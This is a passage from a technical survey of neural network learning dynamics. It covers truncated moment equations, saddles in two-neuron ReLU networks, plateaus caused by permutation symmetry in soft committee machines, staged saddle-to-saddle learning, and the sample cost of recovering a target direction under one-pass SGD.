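| Overlap ρ | Exact slope | Degrees 1 and 2 only | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2659 | 0.2659 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 1.1% |
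| 0.9 | 0.428 | 0.393 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 18% |

For ReLU, leaving out the higher-degree terms causes only a modest numerical error, even at large overlaps, but it loses information about individual neurons. If all the output weights are equal, the terms of the first two degrees depend on the neurons only through the sums Σ w_i and Σ w_i w_iᵀ, which many different sets of neurons share. The truncated equations can therefore describe how the whole layer approaches the target, but not how a particular neuron comes to represent a particular part of it.

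Zhou, Barbier and Goldt studied this limit of the truncation in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026). They trained a student network to imitate a teacher with the same number k of hidden neurons, where k grows in proportion to d and all the output weights are fixed and equal. Each neuron has about k overlaps with the others, of typical size 1/√d. The sum of their squares stays of order one as the network grows, but the sums of their third and fourth powers shrink roughly as 1/d. Early in training, the equations therefore reduce to a few collective variables, which track how well the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher. This reduction also assumes that the overlaps are Gaussian.

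At the end of this stage, the student has matched the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, and no student neuron closely resembles any single teacher neuron. The terms of degree three and higher later resolve this ambiguity, and individual neurons specialise. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of k^r/(log k)^(r−2) training steps, where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation's expansion (3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU). They could predict when the simple equations stop working but found no small closed set of equations to replace them.

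An analyst also cannot discard the low-degree terms once the network has learned them. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) shows that the terms from earlier components of a target continue to affect how a two-layer network's weights change while it learns later ones. The network has to keep fitting the earlier components while it learns the next one.

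### Two ReLU neurons and a linear target

Coupling can cause trouble with as few as two neurons. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analysed the network

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ ReLU(w₂·x),

with v₁ and v₂ positive, as it learns the linear target a·x from Gaussian inputs. Here a is a fixed vector rather than an output weight. The network can fit the target exactly by setting v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a, so that one neuron handles the inputs with a·x > 0 and the other handles the rest.

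With unlimited data, the averages have closed forms. If θ is the angle between the two neurons and ŵ₁ is w₁ divided by its length, then

dw₁/dt = ½v₁a − ½v₁²w₁ + (v₁v₂/2π)(|w₂| sin θ ŵ₁ + (π − θ)w₂).

The last term couples the two neurons' weights. It vanishes when the neurons point in opposite directions, because no input then activates both. It is strongest when they point the same way, and training can get stuck there.

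For any c > 0, let v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca. Both neurons are then active exactly when a·x > 0. On those inputs, the output is (c + 1)a·x − c a·x = a·x, which is correct. On the other half of the inputs, both neurons are off and the output is zero. Every weight has a zero gradient, because the residual is zero wherever a neuron is active. The remaining loss is |a|²/4, half the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

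Tinaz and colleagues prove that these points, together with a mirror-image family for c < −1, are the only stationary points with positive output weights v₁ and v₂ besides the exact solutions. They are non-strict saddles, which have no direction of negative curvature. Tilting both weighted vectors v₁w₁ and v₂w₂ by the same small amount ε perpendicular to a lowers the loss, but only in proportion to ε³. The tilt then follows the growth equation with p = 3, so halving the initial tilt roughly doubles the escape time. In one simulation with v₁ = v₂ = 1, both neurons started near 1.5a, and gradient descent stalled near a saddle with one neuron at a and the other at 2a.

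General theorems about escaping saddles usually rely on negative curvature, so they do not help here. Tinaz and colleagues instead follow the whole path of gradient descent from a small random start and show that it stays away from the saddles. Gradient descent trains both layers and reuses the same examples at every step. The proof divides training into three phases.

- **Alignment.** While the output is small, the target term dominates the equation for w₁. It pushes w₁ towards a, and a matching term pushes w₂ towards −a. Both come within 9 degrees of their final directions in a training time that does not depend on the starting scale.
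- **Growth.** The weights in both layers grow while the directions stay close to ±a. This takes a time proportional to the logarithm of √|a| divided by the starting scale.
- **Refinement.** The neurons now point in nearly opposite directions. Whenever the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, the squared gradient is at least 0.05 times the loss times the smaller of v₁² and v₂². This rules out the saddles, where the angle is zero, and makes the error shrink by a constant factor per step.

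The theorem requires a number of examples proportional to d, which is the best possible scaling. With a finite sample, the measured gradient differs from the gradient averaged over all inputs, and these differences could accumulate over many steps. Tinaz and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks in proportion to the network's remaining error, so it does not prevent convergence to the exact solution.

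The explicit constants in the theorem's proof limit the starting scale to at most around 10⁻³⁵⁷ times √|a|. This limit seems to be a weakness of the proof rather than of gradient descent, since a simulation that started at a scale of 10⁻⁴ showed the same three phases.

The restriction to two neurons with opposite output signs is more serious. Two random output weights have the same sign half the time, and the network's output then cannot take both positive and negative values. In the simulations, two-neuron networks got stuck only when the signs matched. Networks with more neurons usually reached an exact solution, although the individual neurons no longer aligned with ±a, only the sums of v_iw_i over neurons with the same output sign. Tinaz and colleagues leave a proof for more than two neurons to future work. In a paper on linear targets, Boursier and Flammarion allow more neurons but restrict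 the data so that the neurons' activation patterns stop changing after the early phase.

### Cases in which the equations close

Some nonlinear networks avoid the closure problem. If σ(z) = z² and every output weight is fixed at 1, then f(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ w_i w_iᵀ. Each neuron obeys dw_i/dt = 2Rw_i, with R = E[(y − f(x)) x xᵀ], and therefore

dQ/dt = 2(RQ + QR).

This equation is closed because R depends on the weights only through Q. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves that the reduction is exact for networks of this type.

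A closed equation can still be hard to solve. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives a similar matrix equation and describes it as impossible to solve in general, except for special starting weights or data. When the matrices involved share eigenvectors, it reduces to the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competing populations. The matrix Q has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is fewer than the number of weights only when the network has more than about d/2 neurons. Rotating the neurons into one another leaves Q unchanged, so the equation does not show which neuron learned what.

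If the output weights are trained as well, the equations no longer close. The output then depends on Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ, whose rate of change involves Σ a_i² w_i w_iᵀ and sums of products of four weights. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives high-dimensional equations for this case too, but in terms of the weights themselves.

A better choice of variables cannot always reduce the matrix equation exactly to a few numbers. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) shows that, in one solvable quadratic example, no finite set of equations can reproduce every possible training path in the high-dimensional limit. An exact description needs an infinite hierarchy of moments. The same paper proves that cutting the hierarchy off causes an error that is exponentially small in the highest degree kept, so a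 finite set can still be very accurate.

ReLU networks can behave like linear ones if they have no biases and the data are symmetric. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) assume that for every input x with target y, the data also contain −x with target −y. They also assume that the input weight vectors start along one line, with lengths equal to the absolute values of their output weights, and that the positive and negative output weights balance. The network's output is then linear in x at the start of training.

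ReLU's slope is ½ plus half the sign of its argument. When the output is linear, the residual times x is the same at x and −x, but the sign term flips, so its contribution averages to zero. This leaves half the gradient of a linear network whichever way the neuron points, so the activation pattern may keep changing without affecting the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network computes the same function as a linear network but learns it at half the speed, and they give a closed-form solution for whitened inputs. Their simulations from small random weights closely match this result.

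The two-neuron problem above satisfies the data condition when data are unlimited. If its neurons also start with opposite directions and balanced weights, the coupling term is zero from the first step and training never comes near the saddles. A generic random start lacks this balance, so Tinaz and colleagues needed a longer proof.

A two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent only the sum of a linear function and an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. On symmetric data, where it is equivalent to a linear network, it therefore learns only the best linear fit to a nonlinear target. Deeper networks without biases can represent some nonlinear odd functions, and the equivalence does not extend to them. On a small dataset based on the exclusive-or function, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of a two-layer ReLU network closely followed that of four separate linear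 networks, each trained on one data point. The ReLU network can learn a nonlinear function even though each group of its neurons behaves linearly.

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* expands the loss as a power series in training time instead of using summary quantities. If the loss is a polynomial in the weights, so is every coefficient of the series, and averaging over Gaussian starting weights leaves a polynomial in the size of the model, the size of the target and the starting variance. The paper tracks the terms with diagrams like those physicists use for particle interactions. As the sizes grow, only some terms matter, and in several cases the paper sums them by solving a partial differential equation.

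This method gives the complete average loss curve, in the large-size limit, for fitting an identity matrix with a product of the form UUᵀ. For the corresponding problem with fourth-order tensors (arrays with four indices), the explicit solution covers only gradient ascent, in which the loss rises. The paper suggests that the method could extend to networks with polynomial activations but does not carry out the extension. ReLU networks would need a different expansion because their loss is not a polynomial in the weights.

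Strong symmetry assumptions can close the equations even for non-polynomial activations. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study data with two binary properties, such as shape and colour. They ask whether the direction that separates squares from circles is the same among red items as among blue ones. They call the cosine of the angle between these two directions abstraction, which equals 1 when the directions are the same. They assume an infinitely wide hidden layer, an output layer that is always optimal for the current features, and data that treat the two values of each property symmetrically. The comparison between all pairs of examples then reduces to five modes, each with its own strength.

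In a linear network, the final abstraction is (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y)), where ν_x measures how strongly the inputs encode the combination of shape and colour relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets. If the targets don't encode this combination, ν_y = 0 and abstraction always becomes perfect. With the S-shaped activation erf(βz), the final abstraction approaches that of the linear network as β becomes small, if the output layer is regularised weakly enough. This makes sense because a small β keeps the neurons on the nearly straight part of the curve.

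ReLU has no such limit, because shrinking its argument shrinks its output by the same factor. When ν_y = 0 and the data have some further symmetry, a ReLU network reaches perfect abstraction only if ν_x is at most 1. For ν_x = 4, Yang and colleagues' formula gives an abstraction of about −0.08, compared with 1 in a linear network. The final representation depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets than linear theory predicts.

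These equations close partly because Yang and colleagues assume that the inputs to the hidden neurons' activations follow a single Gaussian distribution throughout training. This assumption rules out separate groups of neurons specialising. The linear theory's predictions about depth and starting scale nevertheless held qualitatively in small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes.

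## Identical hidden units and the plateaus they cause

In the two-neuron ReLU network of the previous section, training could stall only where both neurons pointed the same way. Training can stall at similar points in networks with other activation functions, because swapping all the weights of two hidden neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry.

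### Why equal neurons stay equal

Neurons that start with equal weights stay equal, because each neuron's update depends only on its own weights and on the residual, which all neurons share. The parameter settings with w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂ therefore form an invariant manifold.

If all H hidden neurons start with the same weights, the network computes H·a·σ(w·x) throughout training, so it can represent only what a single neuron can, however wide it is.

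Random starting weights are never exactly equal, so in practice the question is how fast a small difference grows. Let δ = w₁ − w₂, and suppose that both output weights are fixed at a. For a smooth activation and a small δ, subtracting one equation of motion from the other gives

dδ/dt ≈ Mδ, with M = a E[(y − f(x)) σ''(w·x) x xᵀ],

where σ'' is the slope of σ'. Along an eigenvector of M with a positive eigenvalue, the difference follows the growth equation with p = 2. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, it shrinks, and the neurons become more alike. Either way, the rate of change is proportional to the difference itself, so nearly equal neurons separate slowly.

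### Training from identical features

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) tested how much it matters in practice if hidden units start out exactly identical. They built ConstNet, a deep convolutional network that starts with almost all its weights at zero and all the features in each layer identical. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

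| Starting weights | What could break the tie | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No tie to break | 95.40% |
| Almost all zero | Dropout of 1% | 95.46% |
| Almost all zero | Rounding differences | 95.37% |
| Almost all zero | Nothing | 24.79% |

The rounding differences come from the hardware. A graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. Two identical features can then receive slightly different gradients. When Blumenfeld and colleagues forced the processor to compute deterministically, training failed.

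This result fits the exponential growth derived above. With p = 2 and c = 1, a difference of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error, reaches order one in about 16 units of time. With p = 3, it would take about 10 million units. But the experiment did not measure the exponent, and rounding adds new differences at every step.

Because of its identical start, ConstNet usually trained a few epochs (passes through the training set) behind its randomly initialised counterpart. Some runs that relied on rounding alone stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, for an unpredictable number of epochs. ConstNet also failed to train at high learning rates that worked for networks with random starts.

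Differences between features must also be able to spread through the network. In a second architecture, LeakyNet, Blumenfeld and colleagues initialized some of the 13 convolutional layers to average all their inputs, which removes small differences between features. Accuracy was 94% with no averaging layers, 88% with five, 45% with seven and 30% with all thirteen.

An exact tie is therefore easy to break, at least if the differences can spread. A related problem causes plateaus in ordinary networks, where neurons that start out different can become nearly equal during training and then take a long time to separate again.

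### How a narrow network's solution becomes a saddle

*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) proved that every point with zero gradient in a network with H − 1 hidden neurons gives lines of such points in a network with H. It concluded that these lines can cause plateaus.

The simplest example turns one neuron into two. Suppose that the one-neuron network f(x) = a*σ(w*·x) has reached its best fit. Its gradient is zero, so

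E[(y − f(x)) σ(w*·x)] = 0 and a* E[(y − f(x)) σ'(w*·x) x] = 0.

Suppose both neurons of a wider network have input weights w* and output weights a₁ = γa* and a₂ = (1 − γ)a*, which sum to a*. If a* = 2, for example, the output weights could be (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) or (3, −1). The network's output and residual are the same as before, so the gradients for a₁ and a₂ are zero by the first condition. The gradients for w₁ and w₂ are γ and 1 − γ times the vector in the second condition, so they are zero too. Since γ can be any number, these fixed points form a line.

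A wider network could usually fit the target better than this, so it matters whether it can leave the line. Separate the neurons by a small amount ε along a direction v of length 1, while keeping the average of their input weights, weighted by a₁ and a₂, at w*. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by

−½ε²γ(1 − γ) vᵀMv,

where M is the same matrix as above, with a* and w* in place of a and w. If M has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some direction lowers the loss for every γ other than 0 and 1, and the points are strict saddles. If all its eigenvalues are negative, separating the neurons raises the loss whenever γ is between 0 and 1. That part of the line can then consist of local minima, where a wide network stays stuck with the solution of a narrow one.

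M can also be zero, as at the non-strict saddles Tinaz and colleagues found. For ReLU, σ'' is zero except at the kink, where w·x = 0, and the residual at these saddles is zero on exactly those inputs.

### The soft committee machine

Random weight vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so it is not obvious why training should bring them close to one of these lines. The soft committee machine, a two-layer network with all its output weights fixed at 1, provides an explanation. Biehl and Schwarze studied it in 1995. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla analysed a student of this type with K hidden neurons learning from a teacher with M. The activation is the S-shaped function erf(z/√2), and every training step uses a new random example.

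Let b_n be the weight vectors of the teacher. The analysis follows the inner products R_in = w_i·b_n between student and teacher, and Q_ik = w_i·w_k within the student. If time t counts the examples divided by the input dimension d, and r = y − f(x) is the residual, then for large d

dR_in/dt = η E[r σ'(w_i·x)(b_n·x)],

dQ_ik/dt = η E[r σ'(w_i·x)(w_k·x)] + η E[r σ'(w_k·x)(w_i·x)] + η² E[r² σ'(w_i·x)σ'(w_k·x)].

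Here η is the learning rate multiplied by d. As in Mori and Weber's equations, the η² term represents the sampling noise, and the averages depend on the weights only through the inner products. For this activation, the averages have closed forms. With three neurons in each network, 15 numbers replace the student's 3d weights.

Saad and Solla integrated the equations for this case, with perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1 and η = 0.1. The error falls quickly, stays on a long plateau and finally falls to zero. When η is small, all the student neurons on the plateau have the same weight vector,

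w_i = (b₁ + … + b_K)/√(K(2K − 1)),

which points equally towards every teacher neuron. For K = 3 the error there is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. The student therefore removes 96% of the error before any of its neurons specialises.

The neurons reach this state because of symmetry. The linear part of the target is proportional to the sum of the teacher vectors, and it pulls every student neuron in the same direction. At first, any extra pull on a neuron toward one teacher vector over another is tiny compared with this common pull. Weight components outside the space spanned by the teacher vectors shrink when η is small.

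With a larger learning rate, the student neurons on the plateau differ from one another because sampling noise continually renews a random component in each, perpendicular to all the teacher vectors. These components raise the error slightly, but they are not specialisation, which requires a neuron to favour one teacher vector over the others.

To find out how specialisation begins, Saad and Solla linearised the equations around the symmetric point. In the growing perturbation, each student neuron's inner product with one teacher vector increases by a small amount, and its inner products with the other K − 1 decrease by that amount divided by K − 1. To first order, this leaves the error unchanged, so the loss curve stays flat while the neurons begin to differ. The perturbation grows exponentially, with the time constant

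(π/(2Kη)) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2).

This is about 217 for K = 3 and η = 0.1, and it grows in proportion to K for large K.

The length of the plateau therefore depends on the logarithm of the initial differences. Saad and Solla drew the initial inner products between different vectors from the range 0 to 10⁻¹². At the rate above, a difference of 10⁻¹² takes about 5,500 units of time to reach 0.1. They note that the natural size of these inner products is about 1/√d. With d = 10,000, a difference of that size takes only about 500 units, which is still 5 million examples. Their smaller starting values make the plateau easy to see but exaggerate its length.

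### Similar teacher neurons and natural gradient

The plateau lasts longer when the features that the student has to distinguish are similar. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, studied a student and a teacher with two neurons each. Let κ be the angle between the teacher's weight vectors and λ the angle between the student's. Close to the saddle, with both student vectors in the plane of the teacher vectors,

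dλ/dt = c₁ λ sin²κ,

where c₁ depends only weakly on κ. This is again the growth equation with p = 2. If the teacher vectors have length 1 and a correlation of 0.75, so that κ is about 41 degrees, the growth rate is about two fifths of its value for perpendicular vectors.

In their numerical solutions, the plateau lengthened roughly as κ⁻³ as the teacher vectors moved closer together. The equation for λ explains only part of this, since the rate it gives falls as κ² for small angles. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and unrestricted random starts behaved much like the theory.

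Inoue and colleagues then replaced ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent. This method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes in the weights alter the network's output distribution. When two neurons are equal, some changes in their weights have no first-order effect on the output, and the matrix has no inverse. Near that point the inverse is very large, and it more than compensates for the small gradient:

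dλ/dt = c₂ tan²(κ/2)/λ.

This is the growth equation with p = 0. The neurons separate faster when they are closer together, and the time they need to reach a given angle stays finite even as the starting angle goes to zero. With a small enough learning rate, Inoue and colleagues found almost no plateau at any correlation they tried.

Rattray and Saad (1999), in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, had already found that natural gradient outperforms gradient descent in the early, transient part of training. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) link plateaus more generally to parameter values where the Fisher matrix has no inverse. The length of a plateau therefore also depends on the update rule, so equal neurons alone do not make one inevitable. However, the exact natural gradient is hard to compute, because it requires knowing the input distribution and inverting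 a matrix with one row for every weight, although approximations exist for both.

### Abrupt and continuous specialisation

Physicists have also studied how many examples a soft committee machine needs before specialised solutions become typical, without following the training process. They model the weights as fluctuating at random but being more likely to take values with low training error, just as a physical system is more likely to be in a state with low energy. The inverse temperature β sets the strength of this bias. The theory gives the typical inner products between student and teacher at equilibrium.

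With S-shaped activations, the equilibrium state changes abruptly from unspecialised to specialised neurons as the number of examples passes a critical value. This transition also has metastable states, in which a network can remain even though a better state exists.

Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found no such jump for ReLU. They considered a very large number of hidden neurons and a much larger number of inputs. In their calculation, specialisation begins when the number of examples per student weight exceeds

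2π/β + (π − 2)/2,

which approaches 0.57 as β increases. Just above this threshold, the difference between a neuron's overlap with its matching teacher neuron and its overlaps with the others grows as the square root of the excess. The error falls linearly from its unspecialised value of about 0.091.

The transition that Afanah and Rosenow calculate occurs as the dataset grows. They explicitly leave out training trajectories, so their result does not show that ReLU networks leave their plateaus gradually during training. They also leave open whether a symmetry assumption in their method is stable. Equations for training time need a separate derivation, which Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) carried out for a type of shallow ReLU network by expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials. They compared the results with simulations.

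### Learning one unit at a time

In Saad and Solla's example, all the neurons specialise together after a single plateau. Other networks go through several plateaus and gain one or a few features after each. In their paper on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, Zhang and colleagues explain this pattern for any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units, such as hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the input).

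Later work extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction. Equal weights are the only relation between units that training preserves for every activation function, but units with more structure have additional invariant manifolds.

| Property of the unit | Relation that gradient flow preserves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | Two units have equal weights | Any neuron |
| No output when its input weights are zero | One unit has zero weights | Quadratic neuron |
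| Output scales with its input weights | Two units have proportional weights | ReLU neuron |
| Output is linear in its input weights | One unit's weights are a linear combination of the others' | Linear neuron or kernel |

Each such relation lowers the effective width by one, because a network with one fewer unit could compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed point of a narrower network gives fixed points of these kinds in the wider one. Both theorems hold for any training data and for deep networks.

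In the networks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the saddles that training visited were in the last three rows of the table, not the first. Saad and Solla's plateau does have equal neurons, probably because the output weights of a soft committee machine are fixed and equal, so its neurons cannot share a feature in unequal proportions.

The theorems show where a network could pause, but a generic training run might avoid all of these places. To learn in stages, the weights must leave each saddle along a path that adds only a few effective units, then stay near the corresponding manifold until they approach its fixed point, which is the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this can happen.

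Whether hidden neurons become nearly identical early in training depends partly on the data. In a two-layer linear network with small weights, every neuron's weights at first grow roughly as e^(st) along a mode of strength s. If the weights start at size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, the weights along the second mode have a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when those along the first reach order one. With ε = 10⁻⁶, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, this is 0.001, so all the neurons have nearly proportional weights and the network behaves as if it had one neuron. With s₂ = 1.8, the size is about 0.25, so the two modes are poorly separated.

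In networks with quadratic units, differences in the starting weights separate the units. A simplified model of their early growth is dx/dt = x², the growth equation with p = 3, where x is the size of one unit's weights. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second reaches only 0.009. With p = 2 and equal growth rates, the second unit would be at 0.9 in both cases. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore amplifies a small relative difference, so one unit learns while the others remain close to zero.

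When the data separate the modes, many units share each feature and the weight matrix has low rank. If the starting weights separate the units instead, each feature is learned by a single unit, and most of the other units are nearly inactive. Linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax function, belongs to the quadratic case because a head's output depends on the product of two sets of its weights.

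Zhang and colleagues derived several predictions from this distinction and tested them in simulations:

- Adding neurons to a linear network barely changes its loss curve. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortens the plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together.
- If all the modes in the data are equally strong, a linear network has no plateau after the first one and learns all the modes together. Linear self-attention still has plateaus, because its heads still start with different weights.
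- A linear network that starts with large weights of low rank has no plateau at the beginning, because it is far from any saddle. It still reaches plateaus later, because it starts close to an invariant manifold.

The last result also makes it harder to tell lazy from rich training by the loss curve. If the low-rank initialization already has exactly as many effective units as the task requires, the loss falls exponentially, as it would in lazy training, even though the network learns the low-rank weights associated with feature learning.

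They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Both types of network had an intermediate plateau, which lasted longer for pairs that are hard to tell apart. For the linear network, the singular value that sets the growth rate on this plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 1.38 for 3 and 5. Each time the loss dropped sharply, one more singular value of the first-layer weights grew.

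The evidence for the two mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the fixed points and manifolds, and it varies between architectures.

| Two-layer network | Proposed source of the stages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, including linear convolutions | Modes of different strength in the data | Proof for the approximate equations near zero; heuristic argument for the full path |
| Quadratic, including linear self-attention | Different starting weights | Derivation for the approximate equations near zero; heuristic argument for the full path |
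| ReLU, including ReLU convolutions | Different growth rates of directions, as in linear networks | Conjecture and simulations |
| Cubic and higher powers | Different starting weights | Conjecture, with simulations of the cubic case |

The claim about which of the two mechanisms occurs in deep networks is also a conjecture. In simulations, several three-layer networks learned in stages and had the same kinds of saddles as their two-layer counterparts.

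Tanh networks show why the invariant manifolds matter. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the neurons' weights become nearly proportional early in training, as in a linear network. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights are not equivalent to one, and gradient flow does not keep their weights proportional, so the theory cannot predict what happens after the first drop in the loss. Zhang and colleagues do not expect tanh networks to learn in stages in general. In their simulation, however, a network with the activation z·tanh(z), which is roughly quadratic near zero, did learn in stages, one neuron at a time.

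A rigorous account would have to show how close the weights must be to an invariant manifold to reach the manifold's next fixed point before drifting away. Zhang and colleagues say this question is open. Researchers have proved the whole sequence of stages only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, and only in the limit of very small starting weights. For fully connected linear networks, existing results either cover only the first saddle or require whitened inputs and aligned starting weights.

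## Random starting weights that barely point towards the target

Even a single hidden neuron can take a very long time to start learning, although it has no identical neuron to separate from and no others to interact with. Its random starting weights are almost perpendicular to any direction that matters for the target, and the average gradient there can be close to zero.

Suppose a neuron's weight vector w is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and the target depends on a direction given by the unit vector w*. If we rotate the axes so that w* lies along the first one, the overlap m = w·w* is the first entry of w. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and have equal averages by symmetry, so m² averages 1/d and a typical overlap has size about 1/√d.

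Much larger values are extremely rare. For d = 10,000, where 0.01 is typical, the probability that m is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is about 10⁻²³. Making the network wider helps only a little, since the best of a million random neurons would have an overlap of about 0.05.

Theorists therefore first ask how long a network takes to reach weak recovery, which is an overlap that does not shrink as d grows. Strong recovery is an overlap close to 1.

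### How flat the loss is at a random start

In a single-index model, the target depends on the input through one direction only, y = g(w*·x). The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The simplest student is one neuron that uses the same function, f(x) = g(w·x), with w kept at length 1. If c_j are the Hermite coefficients of g, the earlier formula for two neurons with a given overlap turns the squared loss into

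L(m) = Σ c_j² (1 − m^j).

A problem with d unknown weights now depends on a single number. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, define the information exponent k as the degree of the first term after the constant that appears in this sum. Close to m = 0, the loss is L(0) − c_k² m^k, so a larger k means a flatter start. Gradient flow on vectors of length 1 gives

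dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σ j c_j² m^(j−1) ≈ k c_k² m^(k−1),

which is the growth equation with p = k.

ReLU and the sigmoid function have k = 1. The functions z² and |z| have k = 2, because they are even and so have no linear part. The third Hermite polynomial, z³ − 3z, has k = 3, but z³ alone has k = 1, since it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z. Subtracting a linear term from the target can therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one.

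For k = 3, the right-hand side is positive whether m is positive or negative, so a neuron that starts with a negative overlap drifts towards zero and slows down there. Ben Arous and colleagues avoid this by assuming a positive initial overlap, which holds for half of all random starts.

The student's activation may also differ from g. If its Hermite coefficients are b_j, the products c_j b_j replace c_j² in the growth equation. When the first nonzero product is negative, the overlap shrinks and the neuron never aligns with the target. Ben Arous and colleagues also give an example where the loss is a constant plus m⁴ − m². The overlap grows to 1/√2, about 0.71, and stops, so the neuron achieves weak recovery but not strong recovery.

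### Why noise forces smaller steps

The growth equation uses the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, but one-pass stochastic gradient descent uses one new example at each step and never reuses it. The gradient from one example is a number times x, so its length is about √d, or 100 for d = 10,000. Its average component along w* is about m^(k−1), which at the start is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3.

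Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short calculation of what this noise costs. Let v be the negative gradient on one example, without its component along w, and let η be the learning rate. After the step, the algorithm rescales the weights to length 1, and the new overlap is approximately

m + η v·w* − ½η²|v|² m.

Ignoring constants, the second term averages η m^(k−1) and the third η² d m. The third term appears because a noisy step lengthens w in irrelevant directions, so rescaling w then shrinks the part that points towards the target. The overlap grows on average only if η is below about m^(k−2)/d. With η near this limit, each example adds about m^(2k−3)/d to the overlap.

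When time is measured in examples, the overlap therefore follows the growth equation with p = 2k − 2 and c = 1/d. For k = 3, noise raises p from 3 to 4. From a starting overlap of 1/√d, weak recovery takes on the order of d examples for k = 1, d ln d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k.

A continuous-time estimate gives far fewer steps for large k. If the gradients had no noise, the algorithm could use steps of size 1/d from the start, and the growth equation with p = k would predict d^(k/2) steps for k ≥ 3. The table compares the two counts for d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

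| k | Example | Largest useful first step | Examples, ignoring noise | Examples, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | z² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

The random part of v·w* puts the same limit on the step size η when k is 2 or more. Over T steps it moves the overlap by about η√T, which must not exceed the initial overlap of 1/√d. With T = d^(k−1), η can therefore be at most about d^(−k/2).

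Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these sample counts are sufficient for one-pass training, up to logarithmic factors, and that much smaller ones are not. For k of 3 or more, their lower bound assumes small steps. After weak recovery, the neuron needs only about d more examples to get close to the target, whatever k is. So with k = 3 and d = 10,000, about 99.99% of the examples are used to reach weak recovery.

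In their simulations with d = 3,000, runs on the target z³ − 3z took up to 90 million examples, using almost all of them for the search. When the neuron started from an overlap of 0.5 on the same problem, it converged in well under 1.5 million examples. These runs also stayed close to the noise-free path, while runs from random starts differed widely from it and from one another.

Differential equations are of limited use here. Letting d go to infinity before solving them turns the initial overlap of 1/√d into zero, and for k of 2 or more the solution then stays at zero. Starting from a small fixed overlap avoids this, but it skips the part of training that uses nearly all the data.

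### Smoothing the loss

One-pass training needs d^(k−1) examples partly because it uses the loss only at the current weights, w. Damian and colleagues instead average the loss over the points (w + λz)/|w + λz|, where z is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to w. They allow λ up to d^(1/4), which is 10 when d = 10,000, so the average can include points far from w.

Where the overlap is below λ/√d, smoothing weakens the noise more than the signal. For k = 3, λ = 10 and an overlap of 0.01, the ratio of squared signal to squared noise rises from about 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁸. The advantage disappears once the overlap reaches 0.1, but by then the signal is strong enough without smoothing. Damian and colleagues prove that about d^(k/2) examples are enough when k is at least 3, which is 10⁶ here instead of 10⁸. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 dimensions, the number of examples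 needed grew with d at close to the predicted rates.

They conjecture that the noise from averaging each gradient over a small batch of examples, as ordinary minibatch training does, could smooth the loss in a similar way if the learning rate and batch size are right. Explicit smoothing would then be unnecessary.

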